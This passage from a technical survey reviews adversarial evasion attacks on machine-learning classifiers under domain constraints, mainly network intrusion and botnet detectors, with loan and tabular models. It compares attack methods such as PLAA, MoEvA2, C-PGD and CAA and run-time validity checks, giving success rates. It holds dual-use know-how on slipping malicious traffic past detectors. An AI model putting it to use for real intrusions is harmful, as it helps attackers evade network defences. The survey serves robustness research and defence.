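*PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) alters the individual packets in a malicious flow. For each packet in turn, its program adjusts the header length, payload length, flags and delay, then recomputes the flow's statistics. The program is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward when the detector's output moves closer to "benign" and a penalty when the flow's rate drifts from the original or the padding grows.

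Because every statistic is computed from a list of packets, the statistics are automatically consistent with one another. You et al. tested six detectors, two of them neural networks, on five types of attack. On average, 92.78% of the malicious flows that a detector had originally caught evaded it after the changes (range 87.4% to 96.9%). The attacker doesn't know the model or its features, but the reward uses the detector's class probabilities, which a real detector would seldom show to an outsider.

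You et al. did not send the traffic anywhere, and they concede that their evaluation relies heavily on datasets. Instead, they represent an attack's function by a few requirements. Password guessing needs a high rate, a slow denial-of-service attack needs a low one, and both must keep their original content.

The successful flows may not meet these requirements. The rate of the password-guessing flows shifted by 40% to 76% on average, depending on the detector, and You and colleagues suggest that sending more slowly helped them evade detection. If the 76% were all slowdown, the attacker would make about a quarter as many guesses in the same time. The slow attack's rate has to stay low, but it shifted by 33% to 63% because padding raised it. The program can also add flags to a packet's original ones, and a misplaced reset flag would end the connection. PLAA largely solves the problem of impossible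 records, but it is unclear whether the attacks still work.

Flood, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *Generating traffic-level adversarial examples from feature-level specifications*, go as far as writing capture files, the format in which monitoring tools store recorded packets. They start with Vehicle, a tool for formally verifying neural networks. A researcher specifies what the attacker may change, such as only the packet timings, and Vehicle searches for a vector within those limits that evades the detector. Unlike PGD, it is guaranteed to find one if one exists.

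A second tool, PackGen, turns that vector into traffic. It represents recorded traffic as a Markov chain, a table of how likely each kind of packet is to follow another. It then uses the chain to rebuild a valid sequence with the required changes. Flood and colleagues tested PackGen by reproducing denial-of-service traffic and report that the whole pipeline outperformed PGD. A capture file is closer to an attack than a vector is, but testing whether the packets overwhelm a server still requires sending them to one.

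Jin and Apostolaki's (2025) tool, PANTS, uses a logic solver to build packet sequences and is meant to make network classifiers more robust. A solver suits this task because it can enforce exact rules on every packet, while gradient steps tend to break them.

### Changing the command instead of the packets

In *What is the Problem Space?*, Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2026) think that even edited packets are too far from what attackers do. An intruder who has taken over an ordinary computer can run commands on it, but can't access the router to add 20 bytes to the seventh packet of a recording. Editing a recording also ignores how the network would respond. Larger packets use more bandwidth, so the network may lose or delay different packets.

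They therefore propose *host-space perturbations*, in which the attacker pursues the same goal from the same machines, with the same privileges, but through different commands. The attacker does not try to keep the change small, and the change is not guaranteed to evade detection. Whether two attacks have the same goal depends on how narrowly the goal is defined. A slow scan and a fast scan both find open ports, but the slow one fails if the attacker needs the results quickly.

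Verkerken and colleagues collected 316 papers, narrowed them to 201 with a keyword search and read those. None had tested a detector by changing the attacker's commands, and only 12 had collected new traffic from a real network. The closest study, by Catillo and colleagues, delayed packets using the attacking machine's network settings. This requires administrator rights and also slows the machine's harmless traffic to the target.

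For their own test, Verkerken and colleagues changed one character in the command that starts a public password-guessing tool. They trained five kinds of model on traffic from one setting, and nearly all of them detected more than 99% of flows from that setting. The table shows how many flows from the other setting they detected.

| Model | 2017 benchmark | 2017 benchmark, trained on all its attacks | 2018 benchmark | Home network |
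|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 22.4% | 21.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | 49.0% | 7.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient boosting | 98.6% | under 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Support vector machine | 0% | under 0.1% | 0% | 49% |
| Neural network | 0% | under 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's abstract overstates these results by claiming that the detectors can't detect any attempt made with the changed command. Gradient boosting caught almost everything in the first column, though it failed once its training data also included other attacks.

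The public datasets contain only one of the two settings, so the team produced the other with a network simulator configured to resemble the original network. Some of the drop in the benchmark columns could therefore come from the simulator. The home-network test avoids this problem because the team ran the tool with both settings on a network of more than 35 devices and captured the traffic. When they swapped the two settings, the support vector machine and the neural network still worked, but the other three models failed completely.

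This study comes closer to a real attack than the others in this section. The team ran the tool against a real server instead of reconstructing its traffic, so the flows certainly came from password guessing. A count of guesses per minute under each setting would show how much the change slows the attacker.

No domain constraint could have protected these detectors, because every flow in the home-network test came from real machines and was therefore valid. The failure looks more like the result of learning one configuration of one tool than like an adversarial example. The distinction matters to a defender because training on traffic from more configurations might fix the problem without any defence against adversarial examples.

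Whether edited packets are unrealistic depends on the attacker. Verkerken and colleagues assume an intruder without administrator rights on someone else's computer. Debicha and colleagues assume an outsider who can control the timing and size of packets with injection tools. An attacker using their own machine has much more control over what it sends, so packet-level changes are a reasonable model for that attacker.

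### The reply from feature space

Running real attacks takes a lot of work. Verkerken and colleagues list what a test needs: a working host on a network, the altered commands, a capture of the resulting traffic, and the same feature extraction that the detector uses. Most researchers work from public datasets and have no access to the machines that produced them. Traffic-level attacks that don't query the target also take work to prepare. According to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, they rely on a substitute model or a model of benign traffic, which the attacker has to train on data representative of the victim's network.

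The results also stay within one domain, because a generator for packet sequences can't produce a loan application or a Windows program. Simonetto and colleagues wrote constraints for loans, botnet traffic, web addresses and Windows programs in one language and used the same kind of attack on all of them. Comparing domains this way can show whether a defence depends on the number of rules, the type of rule or the model, which a test of one password-guessing tool can't.

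The gap between a feature vector and the real object it describes also varies by domain. A loan applicant enters the amount and the term, and the lender's software computes the instalment. The form is close to the feature vector, so a row that satisfies the instalment formula is nearly a real application, although the applicant may still need supporting documents. Requiring real objects adds much less for loans than for network traffic, where the packets determine the features in complicated ways.

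Nor does working with packets guarantee that anyone has checked the attack. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* criticised existing packet-level attacks in 2023 because their evaluations didn't establish that the malicious function survived. PLAA, three years later, still approximates function with rates and flags. A feature-space study that states its rules openly may tell a reader as much as a packet-level study that never sends its packets. (Training a detector on unrealistic vectors is a separate worry, which Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2025), in *Detection of Adversarial Examples by Adversarial Training*, raise and a later section takes up.)

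### What a success or a failure can prove

A real attack that evades a detector and still does its damage shows that the threat exists, at least for that attack, detector and network. A failed packet-level attack is much weaker evidence that the detector is safe, because the search covers a tiny share of the traffic the attacker could send, and a different command might have worked.

A failed search for adversarial examples in feature space can be informative, whereas a successful one finds only a candidate vector, which may match no working attack. Suppose the constraints admit every vector that the attacker's real traffic could produce, and an exhaustive search, such as a formal verifier performs, finds none that fools the model. Then no traffic from that attacker can fool the model, and researchers can establish this without building any packets.

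An exhaustive search that finds no adversarial example rules out a real attack only if the constraints allow every vector the attacker could really produce. Constraints that are too loose preserve this guarantee and only make the search cover more than it needs to. The theory that Sheatsley and colleagues learned from NSL-KDD is too strict because it rejects some genuine records, so a search confined to it could miss a real attack. PGD doesn't search exhaustively, so its failure to find an adversarial example doesn't rule out an attack even with perfect constraints.

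A norm ball can also exclude real attacks. An attacker who changes a command doesn't have to stay close to the original feature vector, so the new flow can land well outside the ball. A detector can then pass every feature-space test within the ball and still miss the attack. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* credits Pierazzi and colleagues' framework with explaining why feature-space success rates systematically overestimate realisable ones. That holds if the search is perfect and both kinds of attack can move equally far from the original, since realisable vectors are a subset of feasible ones, but the ball doesn't limit how far a real attacker can move.

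## How much protection remains when the attack knows the constraints

Domain constraints shrink the *attack surface*, the set of inputs an attacker can use. Researchers can measure the reduction by counting free dimensions, the values an attacker can still vary under the rules (four out of eight for the client in the invented record). They can also measure the violation rate of an attack that ignores the rules, such as the 82% from 2021, or build the rules into the attack and count how often it still finds a valid record that fools the classifier.

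A classifier can appear fully protected against an attack that ignores the domain's rules and still be vulnerable to one that accounts for them. Simonetto and colleagues found that every example PGD made against one botnet detector broke the rules, but an attack that took the rules into account succeeded on every record. They built their constraint language partly so that a program could translate the rules into a form an attack can use.

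### Rules as penalties

A yes-or-no check can't guide a search, because a record that narrowly breaks a rule fails just as one that is far off does. Simonetto and colleagues therefore turn each rule into a *penalty*, a number that is zero when the record satisfies the rule and grows as the record moves away from it.

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| *a* ≤ *b* | *a* − *b* if that is positive, otherwise 0 |
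| *a* < *b* | *a* − *b* + τ if that is positive, otherwise 0 |
| *a* = *b* | The difference between *a* and *b*, ignoring its sign |
| *a* is one of several values | The distance from *a* to the nearest of them |
| Rule A and rule B | The sum of the two penalties |
| Rule A or rule B | The smaller of the two penalties |

τ is a tiny positive number. Without it, a record with *a* equal to *b* would pass a rule that requires *a* to be smaller than *b*.

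The invented flow record has 6,000 bytes in ten packets. Its mean packet size must equal bytes divided by packets, which is 600. If an attack lowers the mean to 580, the penalty is the difference, 20.

Suppose the attack changes the round-trip time from 0.05 seconds to −0.02. The rule is "the protocol is not TCP, or the round-trip time is above zero". The penalty for the second half is 0 − (−0.02) + τ, which is just over 0.02. The first half, "not TCP", can be written as "one of UDP and ICMP". If the codes are 1 for TCP, 2 for UDP and 3 for ICMP, the nearest permitted code is 1 away, so the penalty is 1. An "or" takes the smaller penalty, so the penalty for the whole rule is just over 0.02. The record also breaks the rule that the round-trip time is the sum of the two handshake delays. That sum is still 0.05, so this rule adds a penalty of 0.07.

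In these units, the penalty for the faulty mean is about a thousand times the penalty for the negative time, only because one is in bytes and the other in seconds. The attacks work on features scaled between 0 and 1. If the detector divides packet sizes by 1,500 bytes and times by one second, the penalties are similar in size, at about 0.013 and 0.02.

### C-PGD

Constrained PGD, or C-PGD, subtracts the penalties from the loss that ordinary PGD tries to raise. With *L* for the loss, *h* for the model's output and *y* for the correct label, it looks for the change δ that solves

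$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon}\ L(h(x+\delta), y) - \sum_i \mathrm{penalty}_i(x+\delta).$$

Each step follows the sign of the combined gradient. Suppose the round-trip time has dropped to 0.04 seconds while the handshake delays still add up to 0.05. Raising the round-trip time reduces the penalty at a rate of 1. If lowering it would raise the loss at a rate of only 0.3, the next step raises it, moving the record back towards the rule. Once the record satisfies the rule exactly, the penalty's gradient is zero, so the next step follows the loss alone and breaks the rule again. With equalities, the attack can therefore keep moving around valid records without settling on one.

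Simonetto and colleagues include only *convex* penalties in the gradient. These have no low points above the minimum where a gradient method could get stuck. The penalty for the round-trip rule is convex because the rule only adds features. The rule for mean packet size divides one feature by another, so its penalty isn't convex. A repair function enforces such rules after every step, for example by recomputing the mean from the bytes and packets.

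### MoEvA2

The other attack, MoEvA2, is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate records and improves it over many generations. It needs the rules and the model's output probability, but not the model's gradients or parameters.

1. The population starts as identical copies of the original record, which already satisfies the rules. In preliminary experiments, random starting points worked less well.
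2. The algorithm picks pairs of parents and combines them. It cuts the list of features in two places, and the child takes the middle stretch from one parent and the rest from the other.
3. It randomly alters some of the child's mutable features. Each one stays within its own permitted range.
4. It scores every record on the model's probability for the malicious class, the distance from the original, and the total penalty. Lower is better on all three.
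5. It keeps the best records and returns to step 2.

The algorithm compares records on each score separately, without adding the scores together. It prefers records that no other record *dominates*, meaning that no other is at least as good on every score and better on one. For example, suppose three records are the same distance from the original. The first has a malicious probability of 0.4 and a penalty of 0.2, the second has 0.7 and no penalty, and the third has 0.8 and a penalty of 0.3. The third is worse than both of the others on both scores, so the algorithm discards it. It keeps the first because it fools the model better and the second because it obeys the rules better, and a child of the two may do both.

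### Results on two neural networks

Simonetto and colleagues attacked a loan model and a botnet detector, both small neural networks. They started from 4,000 loan requests in the rejected class and all 389 test-set botnet examples that the detector recognised. They tried PGD, C-PGD, MoEvA2, and PGD followed by Gurobi, an optimisation solver that looks for a valid record close to the one PGD produced.

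The table gives the shares of original records for which each attack found a valid version within the distance limit, a version that fooled the model, and a version that met both conditions. The last share is the success rate.

| Attack | Loans: valid | Loans: fooled | Loans: both | CTU-13: valid | CTU-13: fooled | CTU-13: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0% | 22.20% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
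| PGD, then solver | 2.43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| C-PGD | 61.68% | 22.03% | 9.85% | 0% | 17.57% | 0% |
| MoEvA2 | 100% | 99.90% | 97.48% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the botnet data, MoEvA2 turned each of the 389 records into a valid version that the detector classified as legitimate. The solver repaired all of PGD's examples for the same records, but the detector then classified them all as botnet traffic. Testing only with the repaired PGD examples would therefore have suggested that the constraints protect the detector perfectly.

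On loans, PGD fooled the model only 22% of the time even though it ignored the constraints, while MoEvA2 satisfied them and succeeded 97% of the time. Extra constraints can't create adversarial examples, so nearly all of these loans had one within the distance limit, and PGD failed to find most of them. Mądry and colleagues' evidence that PGD finds nearly the worst case came from images, and it evidently doesn't carry over to the loan data. Some of the apparent protection from constraints may therefore be due to the weakness of an attack designed for other data.

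The loan model is a poor classifier. Given one loan that was repaid and one that wasn't, it rates the unpaid one as riskier only 72% of the time. Many loans therefore probably lie close to its decision boundary. That can't explain the botnet result, because the botnet detector ranks such pairs correctly more than 99% of the time.

The distance limits also differed. Attacks could change a loan record by up to 0.2 in straight-line distance, out of a possible 6.86, and a botnet record by up to 4, out of a possible 27.5. But on the botnet data, Simonetto and colleagues got similar results for every limit they tried between 0.5 and 8.

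### Why 360 rules stop the gradient but not the search

On CTU-13, C-PGD's penalties cut the share of records that fooled the detector from 100% under plain PGD to 17.57%, without making any record valid.

Simonetto and colleagues attribute this to the 360 relations, each of which can add a penalty term to the function that C-PGD maximises. The gradients of these terms point in different directions, and some are directly opposed. Suppose an altered record has too many bytes for its packets and too many packets for its duration. Adding packets would fix the first fault but worsen the second. The two penalties partly cancel out on the packet count, so the attack gets little guidance on how to change it. With hundreds of terms, the one that measures whether the model is fooled also has less influence on each step.

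MoEvA2 uses the same penalties but only to rank records, so it doesn't need a single direction that reduces violations of all 360 rules at once. When a random change breaks a rule, the resulting candidate ranks poorly and usually disappears in the next round, while valid candidates remain and pass on their values to new ones. C-PGD's success rate on CTU-13 was still zero after 2,000 iterations.

Random search takes longer, though. On loans, MoEvA2 succeeded against 95.45% of records after 50 generations. On the botnet data, it reached 12.92% after 100 generations, 99.48% after 500 and 100% after 1,000. With their original budget of 100 generations, Simonetto and colleagues would have reported that the detector resisted about seven in eight attacks.

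### Random forests, and which measure to trust

A random forest is a large set of decision trees that vote. It has no gradient, so PGD and C-PGD don't apply. Simonetto and colleagues instead compared MoEvA2 with an older attack that ignores the domain constraints. For the older attack, the table gives the share of records with no valid version found within the distance limit, which is close to a violation rate.

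| Dataset | Features | Relations | No valid version, unaware attack | Success rate, MoEvA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU-13 | 756 | 360 | 21% | 5.41% |
| Web addresses | 63 | 14 | 16% | 31.89% |
| Windows programs | 24,222 | 7 | 100% | 39.30% |
| Loans | 47 | 10 | 100% | 41.51% |

Of the four models, the forests for loans and Windows programs had the highest violation rates, and MoEvA2 also fooled them most often. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a model with a high violation rate can still be highly vulnerable.

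Free dimensions look like a better guide among the forests, where the one with by far the most relations was the hardest to fool, but the neural networks contradict this. MoEvA2's success rate was 100% against the botnet neural network and 5.41% against the botnet forest, although both classifiers have the same features and the same 360 relations.

The number of relations is also hard to interpret. An attacker can change 432 of the 756 botnet features. If every relation were an independent equality, the attacker could still choose 72 of those features freely. But many relations are inequalities, such as the limit of 1,500 bytes per packet, which rule out some combinations of values without removing a dimension. Even one free dimension is enough for an attack to succeed if the classifier's boundary crosses it near the original sample.

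The success rate of a constraint-aware attack comes closest to measuring security, because it counts the valid records that get past the model. But it is only a lower limit on the danger. Each success demonstrates a weakness, at least under the stated rules, while a failure may only mean that the search was too short or badly suited to the model. The forest's 5.41% may therefore understate its vulnerability. A forest's output changes in jumps, so many small alterations leave the probability unchanged, and the algorithm can't tell which of them lead towards the boundary.

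### Why the findings of 2020 and 2021 differ

Sheatsley and colleagues found in 2020 that an attack on NSL-KDD records succeeded almost every time despite the constraints. A year later, they found that enforcing constraints restored up to 34% of a model's accuracy. The experiments differed in several ways.

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Main attack | Changes a few influential features, by any amount | PGD, which moves every continuous feature by up to 0.35 |
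| Use of constraints | Repairs the record after each change and continues the search | Repairs the finished example once |
| NSL-KDD features | 41 | 11 |
| Constraints | Values that each protocol permits | Thousands of learned clauses, each covering all the features |

The timing of the repair probably matters most. Like the 2021 experiment, PGD followed by a solver runs a gradient attack without using the rules, then a projection without using the classifier. It never succeeded against Simonetto and colleagues' neural networks, while MoEvA2 nearly always did. The models, data and rules were the same, so the search method alone produced a larger difference than the one between the 2020 and 2021 results. When Alhussien and colleagues corrected DeepFool's examples only after the attack, its success rate on UNSW-NB15 also fell to almost zero.

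The type of attack also matters. In the 2021 paper's comparison, an attack that changed one feature at a time broke far fewer rules than PGD. The 2020 attack could also switch a web flow to a chat service, whereas the 2021 paper's class bounds kept every feature within a familiar range.

The cut to 11 features removed the service feature, which the 2020 attack changed most often. It is less clear how the cut affected the constraints, because some rules disappeared along with the features, but the learned clauses tied the remaining features together much more tightly than the 2020 rules did.

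The two papers don't contradict each other about the domain. Valid adversarial examples existed under the loose rules of the 2020 paper, but PGD with a late repair often failed to find any under the tighter rules of the 2021 paper. Running the 2020 attack against the 2021 detector, and checking the learned clauses after each change, would separate the effect of the search from that of the rules.

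### FENCE and feature families

A gradient attack can handle many rules if it doesn't turn them into penalties. *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) sorts features into *families* that have to change together and uses formulas to keep each family consistent. Simonetto and colleagues took their version of CTU-13 from this work. Each row summarises a computer's traffic over one minute, and each of 17 network ports has its own family of features, such as the total, smallest and largest number of bytes sent per connection.

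FENCE finds the feature with the largest gradient and looks up the family of features it belongs to. It then changes the family's representative, which is the number of packets sent on that port, and recomputes the family's other features from it. If the new record is too far from the original, the attack halves the change and tries again. To satisfy a rule like the one on mean packet size, FENCE changes the byte count along the gradient, holds the packet count fixed and recomputes the mean.

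In Chernikova and Oprea's attack on CTU-13, the attacker may only add traffic, so the infected computer's existing activity continues. They report that 12 extra connections were enough to turn one malicious prediction into a benign one. They assume the attacker controls an infected machine inside the network and an outside address it can send traffic to. This brings the attack closer to realisable traffic than a search over abstract vectors, although the evidence still consists of feature values.

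Chernikova and Oprea also ran the Carlini and Wagner attack without constraints on a classifier of malicious web domains. It succeeded 98% of the time, but the resulting records were invalid. One record had a single computer making 233.56 connections in total, but an average of 59.94 connections per computer. They give 233.56 as the correct average, which would match the total, but the number of connections must also be whole.

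FENCE produces valid records without hundreds of competing penalties because its formulas update the dependent features after each change. C-PGD's 0% on the same kind of data is therefore due more to its penalties than to its use of gradients. However, FENCE requires someone to define the feature families and write the update formulas for every new application, whereas MoEvA2 needs only the list of rules.

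### CAPGD, CAA and tabular foundation models

Later work improved the gradient attack and combined it with the search. Constrained Adaptive PGD (CAPGD) repairs the record after every step and adjusts its step size to the progress of the loss. It also uses momentum, so each step carries over part of the previous one. The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first, because it is fast, and then resorts to MoEvA2. TabularBench, a public benchmark, uses CAA as its attack and supplies datasets with written constraints and trained models, so that researchers can compare classifiers under the same rules.

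Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, used three of its datasets to test tabular foundation models, a new type of classifier. Such a model is a large network trained in advance on artificial tables. It classifies a new row by reading it alongside a set of labelled rows, called the context, and needs no further training. The study compared two of these models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with seven conventional ones on loans, web addresses and WIDS, a set of intensive-care records with 31 linear constraints.

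The table shows the share of records in the class under attack that each model labelled correctly, before and after CAA.

| Model | Loans | Web addresses | WIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| STG (neural network) | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |
| RLN (neural network) | 68.1% → 0.0% | 94.4% → 10.6% | 77.5% → 60.9% |
| TabNet (neural network) | 67.5% → 0.3% | 93.4% → 9.1% | 79.7% → 5.5% |
| Random forest | 64.6% → 27.5% | 95.9% → 48.3% | 49.3% → 11.0% |
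| XGBoost (decision trees) | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |

All the models in a column face the same constraints, yet the accuracy that remains on WIDS ranges from 5.5% to 63.6%. The botnet forest and network showed the same pattern with fewer models. The constraints can't explain why STG keeps most of its accuracy on loans while RLN loses all of it. The foundation models were no safer than the older kinds.

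Testing with a gradient attack alone can make a model look much more robust than it is. Under CAPGD, a gradient attack, TabICL still labelled 82.9% of malicious web addresses correctly, which would make it the most robust model tested on that dataset. Under CAA, the figure was 20.2%. Even that may be too high, because the table uses 100 search iterations, and Djilani and colleagues found that raising the number from 50 to 200 more than halved both foundation models' accuracy on web addresses.

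An attacker may not need access to the target model. Examples made against VIME, a conventional neural network, left TabPFNv2 with 9.9% accuracy on loans and TabICL with 8.8%, about the same as direct attacks did. STG labelled 62.1% of those examples correctly. Transfer was much weaker on web addresses, where examples made against VIME left TabPFNv2 with 90.0% accuracy.

None of this evidence covers network flows. The foundation models accept at most 500 features, which rules out CTU-13. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested TabICL and a newer TabPFN on two sets of network traffic. Their attack trains a substitute for the target, runs a version of PGD against the substitute and applies the resulting examples to the target. It was more effective than random noise of the same size in most settings. But it treats every feature as mutable and enforces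 no relations between features, so Nassiri and colleagues describe the result as a weakness in "model-space". How well these models withstand valid adversarial flows is still unknown.

### One valid change for every record

The "sketches" of 2020 applied one change to many records, but nobody checked each altered record against the rules. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) builds that check into its search for a single change δ that keeps every training record valid and gets every one misclassified. Like C-PGD, the attack uses penalties, but each rule has its own weight for each record, and the weight grows only while the record breaks the rule. An easily satisfied rule therefore doesn't outweigh a difficult one.

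On unseen records, the change was valid and fooled the model at these rates. ConAML is an earlier attack that handles only linear rules.

| Dataset | New attack | ConAML |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic from medical devices | 75.4% | 35.1% |
| Network intrusion data | 58.3% | 10.3% |
| Water treatment plant | 49.6% | 10.7% |
| Water distribution plant | 12.2% | 1.1% |
| Loans | 2.9% | 0% |

The low figure for loans probably reflects the type of rule. With a linear rule, an attacker can choose one set of additions that keeps every record valid. For example, adding 0.1 seconds to both the second handshake delay and the round-trip time keeps the sum correct in every flow. The instalment formula is non-linear, so the additions that keep a record valid differ between loans. Borrowing another 1,000 over 36 months adds 33.21 to the monthly instalment at 1% interest a month but 39.23 at 2%. Non-linear rules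 may therefore offer some protection against an attacker who reuses one change across records, even where they hardly hinder one who tailors the change to each record.

The figures come from an attack that gets normal records labelled as abnormal, so they cover false alarms rather than hidden intrusions. The only rule for the two water plants is an inequality learned from the data, so they are a much weaker test than CTU-13.

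Nishad and colleagues also compared MoEvA2 with a version of their attack that computes a separate change for each record. With a small search budget, the new attack did better on every dataset, including 45.2% to 19.4% on loans and 83.8% to 63.4% on the intrusion data. With more iterations for both attacks and a population ten times as large for MoEvA2, MoEvA2 did better on loans, 69.4% to 56.6%, and the two were nearly level on the intrusion data at about 95%. Each MoEvA2 step then took about 70 times as long on that dataset. Better handling of the penalties evidently recovers much of what C-PGD lost, and a defender who tests with a single attack and a single budget may pick the wrong attack.

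### Nearly valid is still invalid

Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*, used a diffusion model, as NetDiffuser does. Their attack, CARDIFF, alternates between a few PGD steps and a few diffusion steps. Each diffusion step pulls the record back towards the data and includes a correction that reduces rule violations. They tested it on loan data and measured violation as the sum of squared errors on six rules.

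| Attack | Model's accuracy under attack | Violation score |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6% | 29.9 |
| C-PGD | 51.4% | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8% | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8% | 1.8 |

CARDIFF comes much closer to satisfying the rules than the others, and it fools the model more often than PGD. But its score of 1.8 means that some violations remain, and a lender's software that recomputes the instalment would reject even a slightly wrong record. Dogoulis and colleagues don't report how many records both fooled the model and satisfied every rule, so the 39.8% can't be compared with MoEvA2's success rate. The method could still supply good starting points for a final, exact repair.

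The opposite mistake is to discard invalid examples and count the attack as harmless. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) show the effect of this mistake with AURORA, a tool that scores a model's robustness from 0 to 100 and gives little weight to examples that are invalid or far from the original. They used *black-box* attacks, which rely only on the model's outputs, to test an intrusion detector that is 99.7% accurate on clean data.

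With attacks designed for images, the detector scored 83, or "very robust", because most examples were so unrealistic that they hardly affected the score. With attacks adapted to tables, it scored 65. When the AURORA score was based only on the most effective attack for each goal, it was 73 with the image attacks and 13 with the adapted ones. The detector was the same in every test, so a tester who used only the image attacks would not have found out how weak it was.

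A2PM, an attack that changes categories in permitted combinations and shifts numbers by a limited proportion, exposed most of that weakness. It got 84.5% of malicious records labelled benign, taking about 0.16 seconds for the whole set. Without constraints, HopSkipJump, which searches along the decision boundary, fooled the detector on 81.8% of records. That share fell to 42.9% when Silva and colleagues rounded the numbers and restored valid categories after the attack. This is another case where repairing the records afterwards removed much of an attack's effect.

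The detector used only four features: bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the connection state. The rules required whole numbers and valid categories but no relations between features, so the attacks had few constraints to satisfy. An attacker also can't freely choose the connection state, which depends partly on how the other machine responds.

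## Can a validity check at run time stop adversarial inputs?

In the experiments described so far, researchers checked for rule violations after an attack had finished, but an operator could check for them while the detector is running. In the 2021 paper, Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that "any vigilant system could simply discard" inputs that break the domain constraints. Such a check has four steps.

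1. Compute the features from the packets, or read them from the form or message that contains them.
2. Evaluate every rule on the result, with a small tolerance for rounding.
3. If the record breaks a rule, reject it or flag it for an analyst.
4. Pass the remaining records to the classifier.

How useful the check is depends mostly on whether the attacker can fill in the feature values directly, and so submit an impossible record. An attacker who only sends packets can't do this, because the defender's own software computes the values.

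### When the attacker supplies the values

A loan applicant types numbers into a form, and a hijacked sensor can report any reading. An intruder who controls the machine that exports flow records can edit them before they reach the detector.

Suppose an intruder edits a flow record of 6,000 bytes in ten packets, lowering the mean packet size from 600 to 580 bytes. The validity check divides bytes by packets, gets 600, and rejects the record. If the intruder also lowers the byte count to 5,800, the record passes, even though the actual traffic hasn't changed. The intruder has to change two numbers together, but that is no obstacle if the classifier relies on the mean and gives the byte count little weight.

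*CaFA* automates this kind of edit for rules mined from data and reports a higher rate of feasible, misclassified examples than PGD, C-PGD or MoEvA2. Its successful examples satisfy the mined rules, so a check that used the same rules would accept them all.

A system can also compute values from other fields instead of asking for them. For example, a lender can calculate the instalment from the amount, rate and term, and ignore any figure the applicant entered. This removes the same inconsistencies as a check would, without rejecting applications over rounding errors.

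Espindola, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, measured how many edited feature vectors a run-time validity check would catch. They trained a neural network on UNSW-NB15 and took the 4,788 denial-of-service records it detected. Then they ran PGD and the one-step gradient attack (FGSM) directly on the feature vectors, changing each feature by at most a tenth of its range. The attacks could change timing features, volume features (packet sizes and byte counts), or both.

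The researchers tested eight relations. Three each require two fields that record the same byte total to match, and one requires the variance of packet lengths to equal the square of their standard deviation. Three more require the smallest, mean and largest packet lengths to be in ascending order. The last requires all return-traffic features to be zero when a flow has no return packets.

In the table, the last column leaves out the successful examples that broke at least one relation.

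| Features changed | Attack | Fooled the classifier | Fooled it and passed the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | FGSM | 61.45% | 60.2% |
| Timing | PGD | 59.98% | 26.2% |
| Volume | FGSM | 72.41% | 0.9% |
| Volume | PGD | 81.35% | 0.02% |
| Both | FGSM | 60.78% | 0.9% |
| Both | PGD | 80.85% | 0.1% |

The check would stop nearly every attack that changed packet sizes and byte counts, but few FGSM attacks on timing features. Seven of the eight relations concern volume. Only the rule about missing return packets covers timing, and it accounts for every violation in the timing-only attacks. PGD broke it far more often than FGSM did. A timing-only attack that left the return-traffic features alone in flows without return packets would have passed the check every time.

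The low figures for volume don't show that the check would hold against an attacker who knows the rules. Neither attack accounted for the relations, and several of them are easy to satisfy. For example, if two fields store the same byte total, the attacker can copy one into the other. Espindola and colleagues didn't test an attack that does this, but the results for MoEvA2 in the previous section suggest that it could recover much of the lost success.

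### When the defender computes the values

Most attackers of a network detector can send traffic but can't edit the record. When the client in the earlier example adds a packet to the flow, the monitor computes the new mean packet size from the packets it has counted. A program that then checks whether the mean equals bytes divided by packets only repeats the monitor's division.

The same holds for the sum of the handshake delays and for every other rule that follows from the extractor's formulas. No packets can break these invariants, so the check can't reject a packet-level attack, however harmful it is.

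Espindola and colleagues confirmed this for their eight relations. They changed packet timing, packet lengths, or both, at three strengths, then extracted the features again, and every record satisfied the relations. Among 219 strongly correlated pairs of features, none changed sign after the packet edits, whereas direct edits to the features that included timing reversed between 60 and 66. The two kinds of edit weren't equally strong, so the comparison is little evidence of which would fool more detectors. A defender also couldn't use correlations to screen single flows, because computing a correlation takes many records.

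If true invariants hold automatically, a check on computed features can flag a record for two other reasons. The first is an extraction error. For example, the genuine record in the first section has a stored mean of 722, but the exact value is 722.15. Espindola and colleagues allow a discrepancy of 0.001 plus a hundred-thousandth of the larger value, or about 0.008 here, so a rule about the mean with that tolerance would reject the record. The check would also flag a negative delay, which results when the monitor captures a SYN-ACK before its SYN. These flags help an operator find faults in the monitoring software, but they have nothing to do with an attacker.

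The check can also flag an input that breaks a learned regularity that isn't a law of the domain. One example is the probe-attack pattern in the theory learned from NSL-KDD, which a new way of scanning can break. The flag may still be useful because the scan is unusual, but the check is then working as an anomaly detector, so the flow can't be rejected as impossible.

A new kind of attack can also get past a check on true invariants without adversarial search. Zaro removed one family of attacks at a time from the training data and tested whether four detectors recognised it. On average, a random forest caught 76.2% of the removed family's flows and a transformer only 22.8%. These flows came from real packets, and every unaltered test flow satisfied Zaro's eight formulas, so a validity check would have passed all the flows that the detectors missed.

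### What a 1.7% rejection rate costs

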